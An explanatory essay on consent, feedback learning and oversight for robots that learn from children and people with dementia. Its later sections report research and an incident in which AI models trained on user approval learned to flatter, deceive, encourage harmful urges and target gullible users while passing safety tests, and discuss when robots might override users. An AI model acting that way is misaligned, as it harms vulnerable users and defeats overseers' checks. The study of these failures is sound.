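# Consent and oversight for robots that learn from children, older people and people with cognitive impairments

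## Background: robots that learn from their users, and what consent means

A learning robot changes its behaviour after delivery because of what its users do or say. Researchers have tried such robots in schools, in day centres for older people and in the homes of people with dementia, and manufacturers now offer some to households. Many users are children, or adults whose memory and judgement are failing. It is often unclear whether they can agree to the learning, who may agree for them, and what the agreement would cover.

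*Robots and Children that Learn Together* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in which pupils at a British primary school taught French to a small humanoid robot. A tablet shows an English word, such as "hand", with three possible French translations. The robot picks one, at first at random, and the pupil taps a button to mark the answer right or wrong. Each tap changes the robot's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, so a pupil who marks wrong answers as right teaches it wrong French. Of the 58 children in the experiments, some taught the robot and the others practised alone on a tablet. Those who taught the robot remembered more than those who practised alone.

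A woman with dementia might talk with a companion robot at home. She answers briefly when it asks what curtains and lamps have in common, but talks for much longer when it asks what she used to do for work. Over some weeks, the robot learns to ask about her life. Researchers have built the parts of this example separately, and joining them would be a fairly small step. In *Factors Influencing Conversational Engagement in Robot-Delivered Individual Cognitive Stimulation Therapy*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) placed a robot with eight people with dementia for a week each. Answers to personalised questions lasted 17.3 seconds on average, against about 10 seconds for generic ones. That robot learned only when to speak, by fitting its pauses to the user's pace. In *Learning-Based Strategy Design for Robot-Assisted Reminiscence Therapy*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had a robot learn which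 conversational moves get a person with dementia to talk, but the person was a computer simulation with settings for emotion, confusion and the relevance of her replies.

### Feedback, and where the learning goes

Feedback is any signal from a user that the robot learns from. It may be approval, a correction, a demonstration, or a sign such as smiling or staying longer. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a common division between explicit feedback, which a person gives consciously, and implicit feedback, such as facial expressions or talk not directed at the robot. The pupil's tap is explicit, while the woman's long answer is implicit because she is answering a question and may not know that she is also training a machine.

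Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, learns from how people touch it. *Effects of Robot-Assisted Activity for Elderly People and Nurses* (Wada, Shibata and colleagues, 2004) explains that Paro treats stroking as positive and beating as negative, and over time comes to favour the behaviours its owner prefers. Most people stroke Paro because it looks like a soft white seal, and they will not know that they are also giving it instructions unless somebody tells them.

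Robots can also misread implicit feedback. Metz and colleagues include the person's knowledge and exhaustion in their formal description of feedback, because the same signal can mean different things depending on the person's state. Akinrintoyo and Salomons saw their participants say less towards the end of a session and suspected fatigue. If a robot treated a tired person's short answers as disapproval, it would wrongly rate its later questions as bad.

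A robot's learning can be local or shared. Local learning changes only the robot in one home or classroom, while shared learning uses data from many users to change a model they all use. 1X, which makes the NEO home robot, describes shared learning in its published answers to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. The company says that data from real-world tasks go into building NEO's "base intelligence" and that owners can opt out.

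*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023) describes how copies of a medical AI system drift apart if each learns only at its own site, until the same input produces different outputs in different hospitals. Manufacturers can prevent this with federated learning, in which the copies train a common model while the underlying data stay at each site. This matters for consent to robots at home, because even if recordings never leave the house, what a robot learns from them can still change the model that other robots use.

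### What informed consent consists of

Informed consent is a voluntary agreement by a person who has the relevant information and understands it. The standard account comes from *The Belmont Report* (1979), written by a national commission in the United States. The report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers must explain the procedure, its purposes, its risks and expected benefits, and the freedom to withdraw at any time. They must also fit the explanation to each listener and check that the listener has understood it, with a short test if necessary. They may not obtain consent through threats or improper rewards. The report adds that an ordinary inducement can become undue influence when the person is especially vulnerable. This could apply when researchers offer a child a robot that the child already loves.

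Consent requires capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. It depends on the decision as much as on the person. Someone may be able to decide whether to hold a robot seal this afternoon but unable to weigh what it means for a company to train a product on months of her conversation. A diagnosis of dementia does not by itself mean that a person lacks capacity. All eight participants in the study by Akinrintoyo and Salomons had dementia, and all had enough capacity to give informed consent.

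Age is an even poorer guide to whether a user is vulnerable. *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices* (Sedenberg, Chuang and Mulligan, 2016) lists elderly people alongside children as vulnerable individuals, but that grouping is too coarse. Wada and colleagues studied 23 women aged 73 to 93 who met Paro at a day centre, and 15 of them had no dementia. The term is better used for users who, because of age or impairment, are less able to understand, judge or refuse what the robot does. Vulnerability in this sense varies in degree and depends on the situation, and a healthy woman of 85 may not be vulnerable at all.

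People who cannot give legally valid consent can still agree or refuse. Assent is their affirmative agreement, such as a seven-year-old's yes. Dissent is refusal or objection, in words or behaviour, by someone who may lack capacity. In *Robotic Seals as Therapeutic Tools in an Aged Care Facility*, a recreational therapist recalled residents who wanted nothing to do with the seals, and others who were wary at first but came forward and stroked them on a later visit. The therapist had to judge whether the wary residents' first reaction was dissent or only hesitation, and a robot would have to do the same.

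A proxy is a person, such as a parent, guardian, attorney or relative, who decides for someone who cannot. The person concerned can still have a say. In *Social robots in advanced dementia*, a study at a Spanish Alzheimer centre, both the participants and their guardians or families signed a consent form, and the researchers left out anyone who was afraid of the robot.

### The Belmont principles

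The commission based its rules on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons requires treating people as autonomous and protecting those whose autonomy is reduced. The commission defined an autonomous person as someone who can deliberate about personal goals and act on the result. The right to refuse protects autonomous people because they can recognize a bad offer and turn it down. People who cannot deliberate also have this right, but it does little to protect them, so others must. The commission wanted the extent of that protection to depend on the risk of harm and the likelihood of benefit.

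The Belmont commission set limits on this protection. It wrote that people with severely limited comprehension should still choose as far as they are able, and that researchers should honour their objections unless the study offers a therapy unavailable elsewhere. It also wanted any judgement that a person lacks autonomy to be reviewed periodically. Third parties who give permission should be able to observe the research as it proceeds, so that they can withdraw the person if necessary. This last provision is probably the most useful one in the document for a robot whose behaviour may change over a few months.

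Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm and to make the benefits outweigh the harms by as much as possible. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. One case the commission had in mind was the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment for syphilis from poor Black men in the rural South. It warned against recruiting people in institutions simply because they are close at hand or easy to manipulate. Shared learning raises a milder form of the same worry if care home residents teach the robot and wealthier households buy the improved version.

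All this applies to research, where an ethics board (in the United States an institutional review board, or IRB) must approve a study before it starts. Sedenberg and colleagues point out that this oversight mostly ends when therapeutic robots leave the laboratory and the clinic. They imagine a woman of 60 with early Alzheimer's disease who uses an assistive robot in a supervised study, then buys it for home use. The ethics board no longer looks after her interests, although neither she nor the robot has changed.

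### Kinds of consent between people and robots

Written forms cover only a small part of what people permit one another to do. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) takes finer distinctions from the law of intentional torts, which deals with deliberate wrongs such as battery and trespass. The best case is actual consent, meaning that the person is herself willing. She may say so ("you may take my plate") or let others infer it from her conduct, as when a diner pushes her plate away.

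In apparent consent, a person is unwilling, but the other party reasonably believes she is willing. For example, a nurse takes a new patient's blood pressure without knowing that the patient hates being touched. In presumed consent, the actor knows that the person has not agreed but reasonably believes that she would if asked. The law uses presumed consent to excuse someone who pushes a child out of the path of a car or taps a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions. Constructive consent overrides open objection, as when a police officer keeps a protesting driver at the scene of an accident. Sarathy and colleagues add reluctant consent, as when a taxi passenger says nothing while the driver takes a route that brings back painful memories.

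Learning robots rely largely on inferred and apparent consent. The woman in the second example keeps talking, so her robot's designers may fairly infer that she is willing to talk, but not that she is willing to let the robot adapt to her answers. If nobody has told her that it learns, or she has forgotten, then the belief that she agrees to the learning is hard to call reasonable, and without a reasonable belief there is no apparent consent either. Presumed consent might cover a robot that learns to wait longer for a slow speaker, which is about as intrusive as the tap on the shoulder, but it seems a poor basis for learning which memories keep her talking. Constructive consent has no obvious place here, because nothing about a companion robot's learning is urgent enough to override an objection. Reluctant consent may be common in care homes, where a resident can put up with a robot to please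 the person who brought it.

The same smile can be both feedback about what the robot just did and a sign of consent to what it does next. This is a problem because a robot that learns from smiles has an incentive to elicit more of them. Sarathy and colleagues also stress that consent often continues throughout an interaction, that a person can revoke it at any time, and that it can carry conditions. A person might sensibly say, "You may learn what music I like, but not when I go to bed," but few robots could interpret that condition.

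### Why agreeing to teach differs from agreeing to be recorded

Consenting to being recorded is already difficult. Sedenberg and colleagues describe a boy of seven who uses a reading robot for three years. A larger company later buys the manufacturer and, when he is 30, uses the records of his early reading problems to target him with advertising for his own baby. No parent signing a consent form could have foreseen that. Still, a recording's content is fixed, and someone can explain beforehand what the microphone will pick up. Consent to teaching a robot raises three further difficulties.

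The behaviour that the user agreed to will change. Hatherley and Sparrow argue that a patient who returns to a clinic may meet a system that differs from the one she accepted, so standard information may not be enough, and the manufacturer may be unable to state the risks of the particular copy that treats her. They are writing about medical treatment, where mistakes do more harm than they do in conversation. People also live with changing tutors and carers without signing a new consent form each time. Hatherley and Sparrow grant something similar for clinicians, who are used to new tools, but answer that adaptive systems can change faster than people adjust to them. If anything, this applies more strongly at home, where there may be no professional to notice the change. A user or proxy could sensibly agree to limits on how the robot changes, rather than to the robot as it behaved on the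 first day.

The user also helps to change the robot. For the pupil, this is the purpose of the exercise. Tarakli and colleagues build on evidence that learners try harder when they are responsible for teaching someone else, and they want the robot's progress to strengthen the child's sense of responsibility. A child who feels responsible for the robot's success may also feel to blame when it goes wrong, and an honest explanation beforehand would have to address that. The woman with dementia, however, may change the robot without knowing it. In the study by Akinrintoyo and Salomons, people referred to themselves in 67.8% of their answers to personalised questions, against 29.2% for generic ones. A robot that learned to lengthen her answers would probably learn to get her to talk about her life. She might enjoy this, as the answers to personalised questions were also more cheerful, but it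 is more than she agreed to by saying yes to a chat. Deleting the recordings would not remove what the robot had learned from them. That would require unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained system.

Finally, what a robot learns from one person may affect other people. Recording affects others too. HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, an online guide to values in human-robot interaction, gives the examples of classmates who are not using the robot and bystanders in care homes. But a microphone records only people within range, while a learned policy affects whoever uses the robot next, such as the pupil who gets it after lunch or the next of eight people sharing a robot seal at a table. When robots share what they learn, the next user may be a stranger in another country who had no say in the teaching and has no way of knowing who did it.

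A signature on the day of delivery cannot cover all of this. For each learning robot, someone has to decide what agreement is needed for recording, for learning and for any sharing of what the robot learns, and whether the user, a proxy or both must give it. They must also decide what is owed to the other people the robot will meet, and who will check, once the robot starts to change, that those who agreed to it would still agree.

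## How a user's feedback becomes the robot's behaviour

In the French vocabulary game at the British primary school, the robot's policy was a small table with one number for each possible answer to each question, and every tap on the tablet changed one of those numbers. Tarakli and colleagues took the updating rule from TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009 for training machines through human approval and disapproval. Most other methods of learning from users are more elaborate, but with these too, the robot has little information besides the user's signals, and its designers have to decide how far it should rely on them.

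### One learning step

Suppose the tablet shows "hand" and the robot picks *pied*, which means foot. The pupil marks this as wrong. TAMER turns the tap into a number h, which is +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval, and revises Q, the robot's estimate of how good that answer is to that question:

Q′ = Q + α(h − Q)

Q′ is the new estimate, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single tap can move the estimate. If Q starts at 0 and α is 0.5, the estimate for *pied* falls to −0.5. The next time "hand" comes up, the robot tries *main*, the pupil approves, and the estimate for *main* rises to 0.5. Two more approvals take it to 0.75 and then 0.875. If the pupil then hits the wrong button by accident, the estimate drops to −0.06, so one slip has undone three correct taps. With a lower α, a slip would change the estimate less, but the robot would also learn more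 slowly.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer defines the reward and the machine is trained to maximise the total over time. TAMER instead treats each tap as a complete judgement of the action the robot has just taken. That suits a quiz, where the answer to one question doesn't affect the next.

Over many taps, Q fluctuates around the average of h. If a pupil judges correctly with probability p and makes errors at random, a right answer receives +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p. The average is therefore p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1.

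### How well the pupils taught

The 58 pupils were aged 8 or 9. Tarakli and colleagues analysed data from 53, losing the rest mainly because of technical faults and mistyped identification codes. The pupils played the vocabulary game and a grammar game, in which the robot had to sort French words into feminine, masculine and plural by looking at words such as *la*, *le* and *les*. Children who taught the robot in one game practised the other alone on a tablet. They had tried the feedback buttons a week earlier, and their teachers had covered the material two days before. Each game lasted 15 rounds.

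The pupils judged the robot's answers correctly 89% of the time in the vocabulary game and 74% of the time in the grammar game. If their errors were random, the estimate for a right answer would average 0.78 in vocabulary and 0.48 in grammar, and the estimate for a wrong answer would average −0.78 and −0.48. Given enough rounds, the right answer would have the higher estimate in both games. But with five words in 15 rounds, each word comes up only about three times. The chance of at least one wrong tap in three is about 30% at the vocabulary accuracy and nearly 60% at the grammar accuracy.

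Some children were much worse teachers than the average. Tarakli and colleagues give the spread of accuracy as ±0.13 for vocabulary and ±0.29 for grammar. These are presumably standard deviations. If so, at least one child was right less than half the time in grammar, because the mean was 0.74 and nobody can score above 1. For such a child 2p − 1 is negative, and the robot would tend to learn wrong answers. A child could give feedback this inaccurate just by being kind. If the child approves of everything, the robot keeps its first random guess at every question, which with three options is right one time in three.

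Random errors tend to cancel out, but consistent ones do not. A pupil might be convinced that *ventre*, which means belly, is the French for hand, and mark everything else correctly. Each time the robot says *ventre* for hand, it receives +1, so its estimate for that answer climbs towards 1, higher than the 0.78 that a right answer reaches with an occasionally careless teacher. If the five words come up equally often, this pupil's feedback is 80% accurate, the same as that of a classmate who knows all five words but presses the wrong button one time in five. Given enough rounds, the classmate's robot will usually learn all five words, while the first pupil's robot will learn four and settle on the wrong answer for the fifth. Anyone who wants to know what a robot has learned from a child therefore has to check its answers one by one.

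That is easy in a quiz, which has an answer key, but harder for something without one, such as how long a woman with dementia likes to talk about her old job.

The study also measured what the children themselves learned, but its abstract is misleading on this point. Tarakli and colleagues stress in the abstract and conclusion that teaching the robot helped pupils to retain grammar, but the results section shows a significant advantage in retention only for vocabulary. Two weeks after the game, pupils who had taught the robot scored on average 0.90 points above their starting score, while pupils who had practised alone scored 1.70 points below theirs (t(50) = 2.16, p < 0.05). The groups did not differ significantly in grammar retention, or in either game on the test straight afterwards.

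Individual scores also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 4 and 5 points. (The paper labels these figures as standard errors, but they give the right t value only if they are standard deviations.) Pupils who taught grammar rated the game as more engaging than those who practised it alone, and they spent longer on the help panel, which may explain the emphasis. But the evidence of better retention is limited to five French words in one school, and a researcher describing the benefits to parents should not promise much more than that.

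Pupils who knew least at the start improved most when they taught the robot, although the others had less room to improve. The pupils who knew least may also have been the least reliable teachers, since it is hard to mark an answer without knowing the right one. If so, robots most need checking when they are taught by the children who stand to gain most from teaching them.

Other children have taught robots in a similar way. Zaraki, Khamassi and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Reinforcement-Based Paradigm for Children to Teach the Humanoid Kaspar Robot*, found that the robot made only four unexpected choices in 314 trials, mostly because it was trying out alternatives. *The mentor-child paradigm for individuals with autism spectrum disorders* (2023), a review, summarises an experiment in which children taught Kaspar the names of animals. The robot learned about as well from autistic children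 as from the others.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and implicit signals

For many household tasks, it is easier to show the robot what to do than to rate its attempts. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), people taught a robot to sort objects into bins by placing some of them correctly. The robot used each placement to estimate which features mattered to the teacher, such as an object's shape or its distance from a bin, and could then apply the estimate to objects it had not seen.

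The drawback is that the teacher cannot see what the robot has inferred. In simulations, Huang and colleagues found that teachers who got no sign of the robot's progress greatly overestimated it. It helped when the robot showed its best guess, for example by looking at a bin before the teacher put the object down. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) includes an experiment in which people who had only implicit cues misread what the robot was trying to do 35% of the time, and so taught it about the wrong part of the task. A teacher with a poor memory would also have to keep track of what she had already shown the robot.

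A robot can also learn from comparisons, by showing the user two versions of an action and asking which one she prefers. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, tried this with ten adults with paralysis, who watched videos of a kitchen robot moving at different speeds and keeping different distances. Covering every combination would have taken 153 comparisons. The participants completed about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. Their average age was 45, and their scores for communication and social cognition were almost perfect. The method would probably work even worse for someone who forgets the first video while watching the second.

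Shankar and colleagues preferred to let people comment in their own words, which took about six minutes. A language model then turned the comments into rules, such as keeping a greater distance when the robot approaches from the side. A relative or nurse could read these rules and object to one, which they could hardly do with a table of Q values. But the robot first has to understand what the user says. Before the study on personalised questions, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025) tested a robot with five people with dementia and found that its speech recognition often failed to understand them (*In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*).

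Implicit signals require no deliberate feedback from the user. *An adaptive decision-making system supported on user preference predictions* mentions a robot that adjusts its humour to its listeners' smiles and laughs, so a laugh in effect serves the same purpose as the pupil's tap. This method depends on reading faces and voices correctly. A robot that learns this way may also learn to influence the user, which is a separate problem.

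### Why these methods suit dementia badly

In *Somebody That I Used to Know*, Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021) doubt that most current methods are appropriate for long-term use with people with dementia. They build robots for this group, and their reasons are mostly practical.

Most methods assume that a person's preferences and abilities stay the same. But many people with dementia become more confused, anxious and agitated late in the day, which clinicians call sundowning, and their lucidity can vary at other times too. A woman with dementia might enjoy music in the morning but find it upsetting after dark. Suppose a robot plays music twice every morning and once every evening, and scores each good reaction as +1 and each bad one as −1. If it keeps a single estimate for music, that estimate will average (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33, which is positive, so the robot will go on playing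 music at night.

Designers can avoid this problem by giving the robot separate estimates for morning and evening. However, each estimate is then based on fewer signals, and the robot cannot tell from the time of day whether she is having a good day. Over months, the disease will also change what she can do and what she enjoys, so a robot that learned her habits well in spring may be relying on outdated feedback by autumn.

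A robot starts with no information about a new user, so it has to try things to find out what she likes. When the school robot guessed badly, the result was a wrong French word. Kubota and colleagues warn that a robot without information about how advanced someone's dementia is, or how much noise she can stand, may overstimulate or distress her while it experiments. Relatives and carers can reduce the guesswork by supplying facts about the person, which MARIO, a robot that the paper describes, uses to ask people about their past. Developers can also do some of the experimenting on a simulated person, as Yuan and colleagues did, but the robot will then learn any errors in the simulation.

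Carers or clinicians could teach the robot instead, but they are already overburdened and may lack the time or technical knowledge, as Kubota and colleagues point out.

The paper also cites evidence that a standard face-analysis program works fairly well on older adults without dementia but significantly worse on those with it. So implicit feedback may be least accurate for people who also struggle to give explicit feedback. The errors may also be consistent. If the software always reads one woman's resting expression as displeasure, the robot will learn that mistake as firmly as the school robot would learn *ventre*.

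A robot that adapts to its user can still be better than one that never does. Kubota and colleagues cite a study in which a robot adjusted the difficulty of a memory game to each person with dementia, and the players did better and enjoyed it more. They also note that exercises pitched at the wrong level can cause frustration and depression. Learning to adjust difficulty is fairly safe because the game shows whether the player succeeded, so the robot does not have to guess from the player's face.

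### Who has taught robots so far

Studies of people teaching robots have mostly involved younger adults. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compared three teaching methods in a study of eight people aged 24 to 40. All 26 participants in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) were under 40, and ten of them had extensive experience with machine learning.

Hedlund-Botti, Seelam and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Design Guidelines for Older Adults with Robot Learning from Demonstration*, knew of no earlier evaluation of the method with older people. They found that older adults rated the teaching process as less usable than younger adults did. Older adults were also more critical of the robot's performance, though this does not make them worse teachers.

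Ajaykumar, Pineda and Huang (2023), in *Older Adults' Expectations, Experiences, and Preferences in Programming Physical Robot Assistance*, took a robot arm to the homes of eleven people aged 67 to 94 in and around Baltimore. The participants programmed it for chores such as dusting, largely by guiding the arm by hand. They all lived independently and none reported a cognitive condition, so the study provides little evidence about how people with dementia would teach a robot. Ajaykumar and colleagues mention earlier work with people who had mild cognitive impairment, but the programming in that work was meant to train and assess the participants' thinking.

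Researchers often ask someone other than the user to teach the robot. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study in which people who care for older adults, rather than the older adults themselves, will teach a pair of robot arms over three visits to a house at Georgia Tech. The teachers will include nurses and therapists, as well as relatives, friends and neighbours who see the older person at least once a month.

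*Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy* describes a therapy robot that follows a script and proposes its own action when a session goes off course. A supervisor judges whether the action is suitable before the robot takes it, and the robot learns from that judgement. This protects patients from the robot's trial and error, but the robot learns what the supervisor thinks is good for them, and someone still has to decide what happens when a patient disagrees.

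There seems to be no figure for people with dementia comparable to the pupils' 89%. Until somebody measures how accurately people with dementia give feedback, designers have to guess how much error to allow for.

### Interpreting a fallible teacher

Instead of taking every signal at face value, a robot can treat it as evidence about what the user wants. Huang and colleagues use a common model in which people usually choose what is best for them but sometimes get it wrong:

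P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value)

The value of an option is how good it really is for the person, and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she makes fewer mistakes. After each choice, the robot multiplies the probability of each hypothesis about her wishes by the chance that she would have made this choice if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

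Suppose a companion robot visits a woman every afternoon, and today she asks it to leave. Based on earlier visits, the robot estimates an 80% probability that she wants company and a 20% probability that she wants to be alone. The option she prefers is worth 1 unit more to her than the other. If β is 2, the model implies that she asks for what she wants 88% of the time. The weights are then 0.2 × 0.88 for being alone and 0.8 × 0.12 for company, which gives a probability of about 65% that she wants to be alone, so the robot leaves. If β is 0.5, the model implies that she asks for what she wants only 62% of the time. The probability that she wants to be alone then rises to only 29%, so the robot stays.

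| Reliability setting | She asks for what she wants | Probability she wants to be alone, after one request | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 88% | 65% | 93% | 99% |
| β = 0.5 | 62% | 29% | 40% | 53% |

So the robot can obey one woman and override another who makes the same request in the same words. The second woman has to ask three times, and that assumes each repetition counts as fresh evidence. A designer might reasonably object that someone with memory loss repeats herself because she has forgotten that she already asked. If the designer discounts the repetitions for that reason, the robot might never leave.

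A low β works much like a finding that the woman lacks capacity, except that nobody has assessed her and it applies to every request she makes. Yet a woman who cannot manage her bank account usually knows whether she wants to be left alone. A manufacturer that lowered β for everyone over 80 would also discount the wishes of many people whose judgement is sound.

### When a robot should obey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyse the choice between following an order and acting on an estimate of what the person wants. They give the example of a self-driving car, which should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. In their model, a person gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Both want the same outcome, but only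 the person knows what it is. (They divide by β where Huang and colleagues multiply, so a high β in their paper means an unreliable person.)

A mathematical proof shows that unless a person is perfectly rational, a robot with a correct model of her can serve her better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. The less reliable the person is, the larger this advantage can eventually become, although the robot also learns more slowly because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

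The proof appears to support overriding children and people with dementia more than anyone else, but only if the robot's model is correct. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. For example, if a woman tells an exercise robot to stop because her hip hurts, and the robot's model leaves out pain, her order looks like a mistake. Such misreadings seem especially likely with users who have trouble explaining their reasons. In the simulations, a robot whose model included irrelevant features was too obedient, which did much less harm.

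Errors in β matter too, but only for some robots. The robot that is best in theory combines the person's orders with its prior expectations, so a wrong β can change what it does. A simpler robot uses maximum likelihood, so it ignores prior expectations and infers the wishes that would best explain the orders. Milli and colleagues show that a wrong β does not change this robot's actions. In the afternoon visit example, it would ignore the 80% and leave at the first request, whether β was 2 or 0.5.

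The paper also proposes a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations. During this period, the robot always obeys and checks whether its model can account for the person's orders. If the model cannot, the robot goes on obeying. For now, Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience.

That is sensible advice, but their model fits some users poorly. It assumes that the person's wishes are fixed, that she knows what they are and that her mistakes are random. But a woman's wishes may differ between morning and evening, and confusion can lead her to make the same mistake every night. Obedience can also be dangerous, as in the case of the child in the car. *When Robots Say No* (2025) presents a benchmark for disobedient robots, which suggests that researchers have not settled the matter.

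How readily the robot should obey depends on the order. If it wrongly obeys a request to go away, the woman loses an hour of company and can call it back. Opening the front door for her on a winter night may cause harm that can't be undone. Designers can allow for this by weighing the two possible mistakes differently. If they count imposing unwanted company as three times as bad as withholding wanted company, the robot should leave whenever the probability that she wants to be alone is above 25%. The 29% in the example is above that threshold, so the robot leaves the first time the woman with the low β asks.

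### What behaviour cannot reveal

The robot cannot work out β by watching the user make more of these choices, because β and value appear in the formula only as a product. A woman who asks for quiet 62% of the time may have a strong preference and poor judgement (a difference in value of 1 and a β of 0.5) or a mild preference and good judgement (a difference of 0.25 and a β of 2). The model predicts the same choices in both cases.

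Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function can explain her behaviour if one assumes a suitable planner. For example, someone who competently pursues what she wants behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and gets it wrong every time. A robot could not tell which of the two she is, even if it could predict exactly what she would do in every situation.

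Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring the simplest explanation does not help identify the right one. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it adds only two minus signs. Other explanations are simpler still, such as that she wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. A realistic account of human wishes and failings is more complicated, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

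Yet people make such judgements about each other all the time. When a care home resident pushes her plate away, a nurse may conclude that she has had enough, or that she is hungry but has lost track of the meal. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they go wrong. A robot cannot learn these assumptions from observation alone, so its designers have to build them in.

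Despite this result, a robot can still learn which songs a woman likes. Assuming that she smiles at music she enjoys will be good enough most of the time, and if the assumption is wrong, she hears a song she does not care for. The result matters more when the robot has to decide whether a refusal is a mistake, because no amount of data about her behaviour can settle that without a further assumption about her judgement. The safest assumption to build in is probably that a refusal means what it appears to mean, unless someone who knows her well has a specific reason to think otherwise.

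## What robots learn when they are rewarded for approval

The calculations so far assumed that the robot does not cause the user's mistakes. But a robot rewarded for a user's approval may learn to influence how she responds. Suppose a companion robot scores +1 when a woman smiles or lets it stay, and −1 when she sends it away. It may learn to ask about her old job, because she enjoys the questions, and to tell her that it gets lonely, because she then lets it stay. Both behaviors raise its average score, and it receives the same +1 whether it entertained her or made her feel guilty.

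Approval can also conflict with a person's welfare when the robot does no persuading. Kubota and colleagues heard from a carer about a woman with dementia, diabetes and cancer who wanted more than ten popsicles a day, although they upset her stomach and blood sugar. A robot that learned from her reactions would soon be bringing her popsicles despite these effects.

### An experiment with simulated users

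In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this incentive on chatbots in four settings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, played by another language model that rated its replies from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model towards the well-rated replies and away from the badly rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

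| Setting | What the simulated users approved of | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for an urge, such as drinking, theft or violence | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | Replies that did not mention that the booking tool had failed | To report false successes, or to put people off booking |
| Advice | The conversation in general, if they had gone ahead with something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
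| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked for reassurance about selling medicines from her pharmacy. The trained model's reply called the plan clever and explained how to hide it.

In these first runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved of harmful encouragement. The others were independent and did not reward it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful urges in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

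The model could identify gullible users from indirect clues. In one variation, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to treat people who liked red as gullible. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of conversations with the others. By analogy, a robot might respond to signs of dementia, such as repeated questions, without being told of a diagnosis. It might also mistreat people of sound judgement who show the same signs.

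### Safeguards and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up three quarters of the data. They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it changed the form of the deception. The model stopped reporting false successes and learned to talk people out of booking. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which a relative reading the transcript could easily mistake for concern.

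Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often missed the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original. Adding safety examples improved the scores without making the therapy model less harmful. Random checks on robots in people's homes could fail in the same way. If a robot mistreats 2% of its users, an inspector who visits 50 homes at random has a 36% chance of visiting none of those users.

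Reading the model's reasoning did not reliably expose the problem either. When the researchers let the model reason privately before replying, its reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's well-being.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so in practice. All the feedback was simulated, conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the booking tool failed every time. Williams and colleagues also concede that the advice setting was unrealistic, because simulated users who took the harmful action were reliably pleased afterwards. The researchers found similar effects in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still fairly small, and they did not test a robot.

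### Approval from real users

A related problem appeared in a commercial chatbot five months later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

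The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the users' reaction and released it. The user trial counted thumbs up and thumbs down among its measures, so it partly measured what the training had rewarded. A robot manufacturer would make the same mistake if it trained a robot to please families and then judged the robot by how much they liked it.

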